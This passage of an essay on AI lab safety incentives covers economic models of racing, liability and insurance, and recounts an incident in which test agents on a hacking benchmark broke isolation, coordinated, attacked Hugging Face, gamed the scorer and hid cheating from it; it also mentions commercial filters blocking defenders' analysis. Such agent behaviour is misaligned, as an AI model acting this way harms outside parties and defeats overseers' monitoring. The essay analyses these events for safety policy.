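For an AI lab, the closest thing to an injury rate is probably the rate of abusive or false answers. A lab can reasonably be proud of reducing this rate and still learn little about its risk of a catastrophe. The comparison with refineries is weaker in other ways. Engineers understand how corrosion leads to a leak and a leak to a fire, so they know why an overdue inspection matters. Nobody has a comparable account of how a lab would lose control of a model, so a lab choosing leading indicators is partly guessing. A model may also behave better when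 it is being tested, which a valve can't do. Investigators at Texas City found serious damage almost 600 feet from the centre of the explosions, but a model can cause harm anywhere it has a network connection.

Labs have one advantage over BP. They can record everything a model does and rerun a dangerous situation thousands of times in a simulation, which BP could hardly do with a full-size refinery.

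### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. It ran tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work on a task alone. They were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet. Many got stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and some of those were impossible by mistake. Agents began looking for ways to cheat, figured out how to leave messages for each other and reached the internet. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

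Two outside groups investigated. METR measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

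Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI system of unknown origin that had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution and was still checking whether customers' data had been affected. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, and on July 20 the company connected its agents to the break-in.

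OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that there were earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and getting onto the internet. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in one of the company's internal services. The leaders who dealt with the outage didn't know how significant the messages were, and testing resumed after repairs. OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some of the signals should have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. As at BP, somebody had relevant information that didn't reach the right people or didn't change what they did.

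Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents already had a general way to produce the answers but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version didn't run that check, so the agents gained nothing by continuing. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer but rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

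The investigators acknowledge that their work had limits. It did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the security breach. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say this took out nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage labs from inviting investigators in future and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

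OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It blamed the models' behaviour and its own failure to apply safeguards. Training had rewarded some agents for cheating, and they had learned to do it in increasingly complex ways. The system that OpenAI used to monitor models' reasoning in many other settings was switched off for these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate was made in hindsight, but it suggests that a safeguard requiring fairly few resources would have helped. OpenAI later paused some training while it tightened its controls.

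The incident matches much of the definition of a catastrophic failure. It involved no customer, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The harm fell on Hugging Face and its users, and OpenAI was slow to notice it. It is harder to judge how often such incidents happen. A break-in on this scale was new, but unauthorised messages and attempts to probe OpenAI's systems had become more common during an earlier training run and could have served as leading indicators.

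The incident is better described as a near miss than a catastrophe, because the harm was not massive and was mostly reversible. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, though nobody can take back copied data. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get. If so, labs can't count on learning from a series of small disasters before a large one.

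The incident also shows how independence can fail in practice. OpenAI set up the runs as separate trials, but the agents connected them. Once one agent found a way out, hundreds of others could use it. A failure rate calculated from isolated agents would have been of very little use for estimating the risk from agents working together.

### Whether the two kinds of safety are really separate

Some people will object that product safety and catastrophic safety form a continuum, and the July incident is good evidence for this. The two overlap mainly in the goal of keeping agents within their instructions. An agent that stays within them won't buy something without a customer's permission, or attack a company's servers to pass an evaluation, as happened to Hugging Face. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that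 this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. Safeguards that OpenAI had built for customers would probably have made the attack much less likely.

OpenAI didn't use those safeguards in the July tests, partly because it wanted to know what its models could do without them, so the overlap in methods didn't make the tests safer. A hundredfold reduction may not be enough either. For example, if 10% of agents would attack an outside system and safeguards cut this to 0.1%, a test with 20,000 agents would still have about 20 attackers on average, and even one could be too many if it can recruit others.

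The overlap is also much smaller when the danger comes from the user. A terrorist would want an agent that faithfully follows instructions, so the lab has to make the model refuse harmful requests. But refusals can also get in the way of defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company had to run an open model on its own computers. It stressed that this was not an argument against safeguards, but filters that look responsible to most customers had slowed the response to a dangerous AI system.

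The continuum view therefore seems right for agents that overstep their instructions but much less convincing for deliberate misuse. It also gives labs a reason to extend product safeguards to internal tests, even though customers will never ask for them there.

A different objection is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. AI-assisted fraud, fake sexual images and biased decisions already have documented victims, while a catastrophe is hypothetical. Warnings about catastrophe can also flatter a lab by making its product sound immensely powerful. Lawmakers and safety staff have limited time, so focusing on one problem can leave less time for another. The Baker Panel's findings on BP offer some support for this. The panel found that headquarters had launched so many well-meant programmes that refinery staff were overloaded, and thought this might have weakened process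 safety.

The argument about clean records also supports this objection. If four years without a catastrophe can't show that the risk is low, they can't show that it is high either. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill a million people. At a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, and at 1 in 100 it is 10,000. Nobody can currently measure which probability is closer to the truth, so how much priority this work should get depends heavily on judgement. Researchers can at least try to count fraud victims.

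This kind of uncertainty is a poor reason to assume the lower figure. Spending less on catastrophic safety would not necessarily mean spending more on victims of fraud. Both kinds of safety work also compete with the training of new models for computing power. At BP, the fall in injuries was worthwhile, and the refineries also needed better process safety.

The July incident also makes it harder to separate present harms from future ones. A loss of control over AI agents was a present harm for staff at Hugging Face, who worked around the clock to deal with an attack that no human had ordered.

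## Why competition may underfund the prevention of catastrophes

Economists have a fairly standard argument that competing firms will spend too little on preventing catastrophes. Applied to AI labs, it goes like this:

1. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the lab.
2. Courts can't make a lab pay more than it owns.
3. Safety work uses money, staff and computing power that would otherwise make the lab faster.
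4. Being first to a much more powerful model pays far more than being second.
5. So a lab will spend less on preventing catastrophes than would be best for everyone, and competition makes the shortfall worse.

Harm to outsiders and limited liability would distort a lab's decisions even if it had no rivals. Competition also affects those decisions, through the cost of safety work and the value of being first. Economists have built several models of the resulting race. These models derive results from assumptions and don't measure how actual labs behave, so whether we accept their conclusions depends largely on which assumptions we believe.

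### Harm to outsiders

The people who run labs might be among the victims of a catastrophe, but in most scenarios this gives them only a small personal stake in preventing it. If an engineered epidemic killed 10 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people at random, a lab with Anthropic's 5,300 employees would lose about seven of them on average. Many employees also care about strangers, but the argument here is about which actions are profitable. Self-interest would be a much stronger reason for prevention if a catastrophe could kill everyone, although an executive who weighed only her own death against great wealth would still be ignoring everyone else's deaths.

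A better objection is that labs also ignore some of the good they do. A customer who would have paid $100 for a service priced at $20 gains $80, and the lab gets none of that. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) considers a firm without rivals that is deciding when to release an AI system. The harm and benefit it ignores cancel out when the ratio of ignored harm to harm it pays for equals the ratio of ignored benefit to profit. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the firm would pay $1 trillion of that, it ignores nine times what it pays. Its release decision would still be right for society if customers gained $9 for every $1 of profit.

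This works for release dates because waiting hurts customers as well as the firm. It doesn't work for spending on precautions, because the lab pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, however much its customers like the product.

### Liability and the firm's assets

Courts could make a lab pay for harm to outsiders, which would give it a financial reason to prevent that harm. But a firm can be "judgment proof", meaning that it can't fully pay what it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets. The utility may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose only its $100 million.

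For illustration, a frontier lab worth $1 trillion might face a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $20 billion a year would halve that risk.

| Per year | Society | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $100 billion | $10 billion at most |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $50 billion | $5 billion at most |
| Saving | $50 billion | $5 billion |
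| Cost of the precaution | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Net result | +$30 billion | −$15 billion |

A firm that cares only about profit would reject this precaution. It would pay up to $5 billion to halve the risk, so liability still gives it a reason to take cheaper precautions. It would take this one only if it had more than $4 trillion at stake, about twice Anthropic's value after its first day of trading.

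The table assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a firm that takes proper care isn't liable. If the precaution cost $8 billion and counted as proper care, taking it would save the firm $5 billion under strict liability and $10 billion under negligence. The firm would therefore take it only under negligence. If the precaution cost $20 billion, the firm would refuse it under either rule. A negligence rule also requires a court to decide what proper care is, which is hard when the labs themselves can't reliably measure the risk.

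Liability might still work indirectly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe releases even when the worst outcome is extinction, because the same failure of alignment would cause both smaller disasters and extinction. Suppose the $20 billion precaution would also halve a 20% yearly chance of a $200 billion accident. Because the firm could pay for that accident in full, the precaution would save it another $20 billion a year on average, which makes the precaution worth taking.

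I find this persuasive for agents that break out of their tests, since small and large breakouts could have the same cause. It is less persuasive in general. BP reduced injuries without getting its process safety under control, and a lab could similarly prevent the accidents it gets sued for while doing little to prevent a catastrophe.

### Compulsory insurance

If a firm can't pay for a catastrophe, the government could require it to insure against one. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 whose activity has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, her expected liability is $1,000. If the law makes her buy $500,000 of cover, she pays a fair premium of $5,000, so she takes more of the harm into account when deciding whether to go ahead with the activity. She also has more reason to be careful,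 provided the insurer can see how careful she is and adjusts the premium accordingly.

In the earlier example, the firm would need more than $3 trillion of insurance before its premium savings plus the $5 billion it already saves exceeded the $20 billion cost. Anthropic's warning about insurers suggests that much insurance may not be available.

If insurers can't tell careful firms from careless ones, both pay the same premium, and each has passed part of its potential loss to the insurer. Shavell found that compulsory insurance can make firms less careful in this case, and that requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets may work better. However, an asset requirement also excludes poorer firms whose work would have been worth the risk.

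An insurer would share some of the customers' difficulty in checking catastrophic safety, but it could require a lab to show its internal tests and incident records before selling it cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, bases his case for compulsory insurance on powers like this. Insurers in other industries have audited their customers, enforced private safety codes and paid for safety research. Trout thinks this can work especially well for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a product's buyers, because the market does little to discipline firms for such accidents. He proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks at a few major developers. He would prefer a mutual insurer, owned by the labs it insures, and would not let a lab meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns.

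Mutual insurance seems the most promising version to me, because each lab would help pay for the others' disasters and so would want to know what they were doing. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, although it didn't fund his research. He acknowledges that insurers have sometimes set prices too low to win market share, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

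Whether insurance can help prevent AI catastrophes probably depends mainly on whether insurers must price the risk accurately. If they must, insurance is unlikely to help, because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. If most of the benefit comes from insurers' inspections, a rough price could be enough.

### Speed, safety and the value of being first

Safety work and speed compete for staff and computing power, but the monitoring that OpenAI left switched off before the Hugging Face break-in would have needed little of either. Ordinary carelessness explains this omission better than competition does. Some safety work makes models easier to sell, which is the main reason to think the market might reward it.

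The value of being first is harder to assess. Choi and colleagues describe several ways an early lead could last. A lab with more users collects more data to improve its model. A lab with better internal models can use them to build the next one faster. Customers may also find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits and connects to their other software.

So far, labs' leads have been short. A lab may still expect the next lead to last, especially if AI starts to do most of the research, and this expectation drives a race. RAND, writing about competition between national economies, warns against both overreacting to a temporary lead and underestimating the conditions that make a lead durable.

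Releasing second can even be an advantage. In the model of Choi and colleagues, the first release shows the market whether a technology is safe, so a firm may wait for its rival to release first. They find that competition can lead to too few early releases as well as too many. Premature release becomes more likely when the first mover gains more and when the firms' technologies are similar. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, firms go from releasing too early to waiting for each other. At still higher risk, neither releases early, just as they would choose if they coordinated.

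### A simple race

A small model, which is only an illustration, shows how the value of winning affects safety. There are n firms with equal budgets. Firm i puts a share xᵢ of its budget into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is its share of all the speed in the race, xᵢ/Σx. If it wins, it succeeds safely with probability 1 − xᵢ and causes a catastrophe with probability xᵢ. A safe win is worth 1 to the firm, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If S is the total speed of its rivals, the firm's expected payoff is

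xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)/(xᵢ + S)

The firm does best where a little more speed neither helps nor hurts. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − 2xᵢ)(xᵢ + S) = xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)

Since the firms are identical, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same x. Then xᵢ + S = nx, and dividing both sides by x leaves

n(1 − 2x) = 1 − x

x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1)

The risk of catastrophe is also x, because every firm is equally dangerous if it wins. This risk is 33% with two firms and 44% with five, and it approaches 50% as more join. Every firm would prefer that they all choose a much smaller x, since each would win just as often with a lower risk of catastrophe. But if the others slow down, a firm can win more often by speeding up.

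Much of this danger comes from the assumption that losing is worth nothing. Suppose instead that a firm gets a fraction v of the prize when a rival succeeds safely. The same steps give

x = (1 − v)(n − 1) / (n + (1 − v)(n − 1))

| Firms | Loser gets nothing | Loser gets half the prize | Loser gets 90% of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | 44% | 29% | 7% |
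| 10 | 47% | 31% | 8% |

In this model, risk depends more on the size of the runner-up's reward than on the number of firms competing. A race among ten firms in which second place is nearly as good as first produces much less risk than a race between two firms in which the winner takes everything.

### The number of competitors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) also models teams that can trade safety for a better chance of winning. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score always wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

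Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of the n teams lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se to it, where e is enmity. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), as long as this is below 1. With μ and e both set to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Lower enmity reduces the risk, and so does a larger μ, because cutting safety then raises a team's chance of winning by less.

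Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger, even in this model. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 3.0% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five.

A newer model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), concerns firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of existential catastrophe but delays arrival. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, more of the pool goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

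Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In smaller markets, firms can expect to benefit from achieving it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls a similar situation the "suicide region". In an account by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

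A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −2 to each firm whoever causes it, and AGI has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. Building AGI is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 to a firm with no rivals, so it would stay out. If a rival is going ahead anyway, staying out is worth −0.8. Joining, with an even chance of winning and no change in the risk, is worth 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the firm joins. However, if each firm were confident that the other would stay out, both would stay out. The obstacle in this example is mistrust, which better information about rivals could remove.

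More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner in this model, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because developers can then spend more on safety alongside capability. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated market. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for each. This conflicts with the idea of restricting funding for the race, but it fits the earlier observation that a growing lab can afford more unseen safety work.

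Polborn had previously reached nearly the opposite result about the number of firms. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), the most reckless player alone determines the risk, and a catastrophe destroys everyone. Two competitors are the worst case, and adding more makes the equilibrium safer. With more rivals, a small increase in recklessness does less to improve a player's chance of winning, while the player's own survival is still at risk.

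In the simple race above, by contrast, a firm cares about causing a catastrophe only because that would spoil a win, and with many rivals it seldom wins. Polborn's result also depends on how players value the prize. His equilibrium condition implies that three players are more reckless than two if winning is worth more to them than avoiding a catastrophe. Two models by the same economist produce conflicting results on the basic question of whether more competitors help, which is a good reason not to base merger policy on either.

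### Commitments and common rules

In the simple race with two firms, suppose one firm could credibly commit to putting only 28% of its budget into speed, instead of 33%. Its rival's best response is to cut its own share to about 32%, because it now needs less speed to win. The risk falls from 33% to 30%, and expected payoffs rise from 0.33 each to 0.34 for the firm that made the commitment and 0.36 for its rival. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that a convincing commitment to safety by one company should slow its competitors and can leave all of them better off.

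The improvement is small, though. If a rule held both firms to a speed of 10%, the risk would be 10% and each would have an expected payoff of 0.45. But a firm that secretly raised its speed to 23% could expect 0.54, so somebody would have to enforce the rule. Labs therefore have selfish reasons both to ask for common rules and to want an exception for themselves.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the difference between a race and a common rule. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs choose how much computing power to put into capability research, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Slowing down reduces the risk because safety research has more time to accumulate. In the model, racing labs get through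 this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises the labs' own joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%.

A lab that adopted the slower pace alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only partway. Putting more computing power into safety wouldn't substitute for time either. If every lab raised that share from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the risk would still be 53.6%. Gan therefore expects voluntary audits without a speed limit to do little to slow the race.

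Gan also separates two reasons why labs race. Each lab wants the prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The prize accounts for 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the order in which he removes the two causes. That share falls to 44% if he assumes a 25% risk at full speed instead of 75%. So even perfect liability might leave much of the problem in place, because a lab that paid for all the harm it caused would still want to beat its rivals.

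These figures are less informative about real labs than they look. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements rather than measurements, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of competition so that labs in the model race at that speed. The model can therefore be used to work out how strong competition would have to be if labs behaved this way, but not whether they do. If the period lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of competition would fit his assumptions.

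*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) challenges the pessimistic argument most directly. It models when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and once the better of the two firms' AI systems gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Unlike the teams in Armstrong's model, each firm can watch the other and change its speed at any time. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are possible, so the outcome depends heavily on what the firms expect of each other. When the risk is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but simply racing at full speed no longer is. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms also favour restraint.

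This is encouraging about extreme dangers, but "high" means high for the firms. Suppose their profits would grow by 4% a year if both raced and by 2% if both kept pace with safety. Even if the firms agreed perfectly, they would gain from slowing down only if racing carried a constant risk of more than 2% a year. So they would accept the 1% risk in the liability example, which costs society $100 billion a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also considered society's losses.

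The models also differ on transparency. Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, because a team that sees a close rival behind it cuts its safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The difference probably comes from timing. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting their speed, so they can also use it to notice when a rival has stopped cooperating, and respond. Today's labs seem closer to the second case, since they release new AI models every few months. But labs also use models internally before releasing them, and the longer they wait to release, the bigger the lead they can build before rivals find out.

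## Why competition may reward safety

The opposing argument is that competition rewards safety because an unreliable model is a bad product. Businesses prefer a model that follows instructions and protects their data, so a lab that builds one wins customers from careless rivals. It also attracts researchers who care about safety. Rivals then copy the lab's safety practices to keep up, which improves safety across the industry. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top".

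According to Semafor, Amodei argues that the easily controlled models enterprises want are also necessary to avoid disaster. In this view, enterprise demand funds some work on preventing catastrophes as a by-product. The argument depends on how closely the control customers want matches the control that would prevent a catastrophe.

### InstructGPT

The best historical evidence that competition may reward safety comes from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in early 2022. Its predecessor, GPT-3, was trained only to predict text, so when asked to explain something, it might reply with a list of similar questions.

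Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI describe how they trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the reward when training GPT-3 further.

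People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. A method from alignment research thus pleased users with far less computing power than a bigger model would have needed, and OpenAI later used a similar method for ChatGPT.

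But InstructGPT was mainly better than GPT-3 at doing what users asked. It made up facts less often but showed no significant improvement on tests of bias, and it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when users explicitly requested it. Customers would pay for a model that follows instructions better, but so would someone planning an attack. The method also helped make chatbots profitable, which brought more money into the competition between labs.

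### Staff and rivals

Employees can judge some of the safety work that customers never see. A researcher inside a lab knows whether a dangerous-capability test was rushed or whether executives ignored a warning. If she prefers to work for a careful lab, that lab can recruit her more easily or pay her less. This hiring advantage is probably the best reason to expect competition to directly support work on preventing catastrophes. The effect is weaker at a lab that careful researchers have already left, because those who remain may put less pressure on it.

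Rivals will follow one lab's safety example only if they can see the practice and expect to lose something by not copying it. Safety frameworks did spread from lab to lab, although some later became weaker. An example alone may have only a small effect, since when one firm slowed down in the simple race described in the previous section, its rival responded only slightly.

Setting an example also requires a lab to stay near the frontier, where its models add to the pressure on other labs to move faster. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, prefers legislation. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argues that the race might not have escalated if the labs had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

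### Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes when profit alone would lead companies to invest in safety. It considers one lab that sells access to an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, it damages the agency's reputation but not the lab's.

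An agency's cost of serving one more customer is

c = a + b/N^β

Here N is the effective amount of safety training data. The cost of serving a customer with a perfectly trained model is a, which includes ordinary production costs. The extra cost of accidents at the starting level of safety, N = 1, is b, and β measures how quickly that cost falls as N grows. For example, with a = $10, b = $4 and β = 0.5, serving a customer costs $14 when N is 1, $12 when N is 4 and $11 when N is 16, so each halving of the accident cost takes four times as much data.

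The companies act in this order:

1. The lab chooses how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the lab over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and demand determines prices.

The lab's n units of data add only n^ρ to N, where ρ is between 0 and 1, because general data fits a particular task less well than a firm's own data. If ρ is 0.5, 100 units from the lab help an agency only as much as 10 of its own, but they help every agency at once.

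Tsoy solves the model backwards. Let A be the profit a firm loses when its unit cost rises by one, and let λ be the price of a unit of data. A firm keeps adding data until the next unit saves exactly what it costs:

βAb/N^(β+1) = λ

N = (βAb/λ)^(1/(β+1))

A firm with lower costs takes customers from its rivals. This is a gain for the firm, but it largely cancels out across the industry. As a result, A is larger for a single firm than for the industry, and competing firms buy more safety than would maximise their combined profits. The table applies Tsoy's formulas with β = 0.5, assuming that the firms do at least some of their own training. A similarity of 0 would mean that customers never see the products as substitutes, and 1 would mean that they see them as identical.

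| Firms | Similarity of products | Safety data, relative to the level that maximises industry profit | Safety data, relative to the level that is best for firms and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 121% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 141% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 176% | 96% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 238% | 112% |

The last column includes customers' gains from the products but excludes any accident harm that firms don't pay for. At a similarity of 0.5, going from two firms to five reduces the safety data behind each firm's product by about 22%, because each firm sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. The level that maximises industry profit falls faster, so the percentages don't mean that more competitors bring more safety.

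The lab has a weaker incentive because it invests before it bargains over fees. Suppose extra safety training would cost the lab $6 million and be worth $10 million to its customers. If the lab captures half of that value in fees, it would recover only $5 million, so it doesn't do the training, even though the lab and its customers would together gain $4 million. Charging by use, as Anthropic mostly does, makes this worse, because higher fees raise each firm's unit cost. With five firms and a similarity of 0.5, the lab would recover only about 43% of the value.

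When a lab's customers also do some safety training, the lab always invests less in it than would maximise industry profit. If the lab does all the safety training, competition among its customers can push its investment above that level.

A minimum safety standard helps in this model. If the standard applies to the firms' products and is stricter than they would choose, they add training, and the lab invests at least as much as before. If it applies to the lab's model, the firms may cut their own training, but total safety doesn't fall. A moderate standard for the lab can even raise the industry's profits, because it forces the lab to make an investment that customers value but wouldn't fully pay for. Too strict a standard could stop firms from using AI or drive the lab out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement.

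The model offers less support for a race to the top than it may seem to, because the competition that increases safety is between travel agencies rather than labs. In Tsoy's sketch of a market with several labs, competition lowers their fees but doesn't change safety investment. Having the option to use a free open model has the same effect. If firms do build on an open model, safety investment is generally lower because they no longer benefit from a lab's own safety training.

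The model also excludes catastrophic risks, as Tsoy makes clear. It covers smaller errors that become rarer at a predictable rate as training data grows, and nobody has the data to estimate such a rate for catastrophes. Tsoy's cost b also includes only the firms' own losses, so it would leave out most of the harm from a catastrophe.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon, a very large customer, punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions on Claude. The Pentagon had used Claude since March 2025 under a special policy for government customers. In September 2025, it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

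The Pentagon ended Anthropic's contract on February 27. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. On March 4, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its products in their work for the department.

Anthropic's direct loss was probably small. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts OpenAI's Pentagon contract at $200 million. A contract that size would equal about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The ban on contractors could have cost Anthropic much more, but its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter.

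It is less clear whether Anthropic's refusal influenced OpenAI, which claimed to have secured the safeguards that Anthropic had failed to get. If that claim is true, Anthropic's refusal may have helped establish limits for the whole industry. Axios reports that critics say OpenAI's agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

Consumers reacted quickly. Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States on Saturday, February 28, and led across all phone systems on Monday, March 2 (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026; The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use, found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher on February 28 than on the day before.

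The 295% figure compares one day's uninstalls with the previous day's, so it doesn't measure what share of users left. Download rankings measure new downloads, not regular users or revenue. Claude had also been climbing before the Pentagon acted, from 131st place at the end of January to the top 20 for much of February, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* (2026). Anthropic said at the time that its free users had increased by more than 60% since January and that paid subscriptions had more than doubled in 2026, but some of this growth must also have come before the dispute.

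ChatGPT later returned to first place with Claude second, and 9to5Mac (2026) called the backlash short-lived. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports survey results showing that in June, 58% of US users of AI assistants relied mainly on ChatGPT and 7% on Claude. Anthropic may have kept many of its new customers, but most users didn't switch to Claude.

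The legal outcome is still open. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation and found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 and that the government urged the full court to refuse on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

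The September ruling shows a weakness in Amodei's argument. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that the company would design Claude to refuse authorised work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Customers want models they can control, but a safeguard against a dangerous use that the customer wants gives them less control.

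### What buyers and investors pay for safety

No sound study has yet put a price on catastrophic safety. The closest evidence concerns privacy, trust and failures that people can see.

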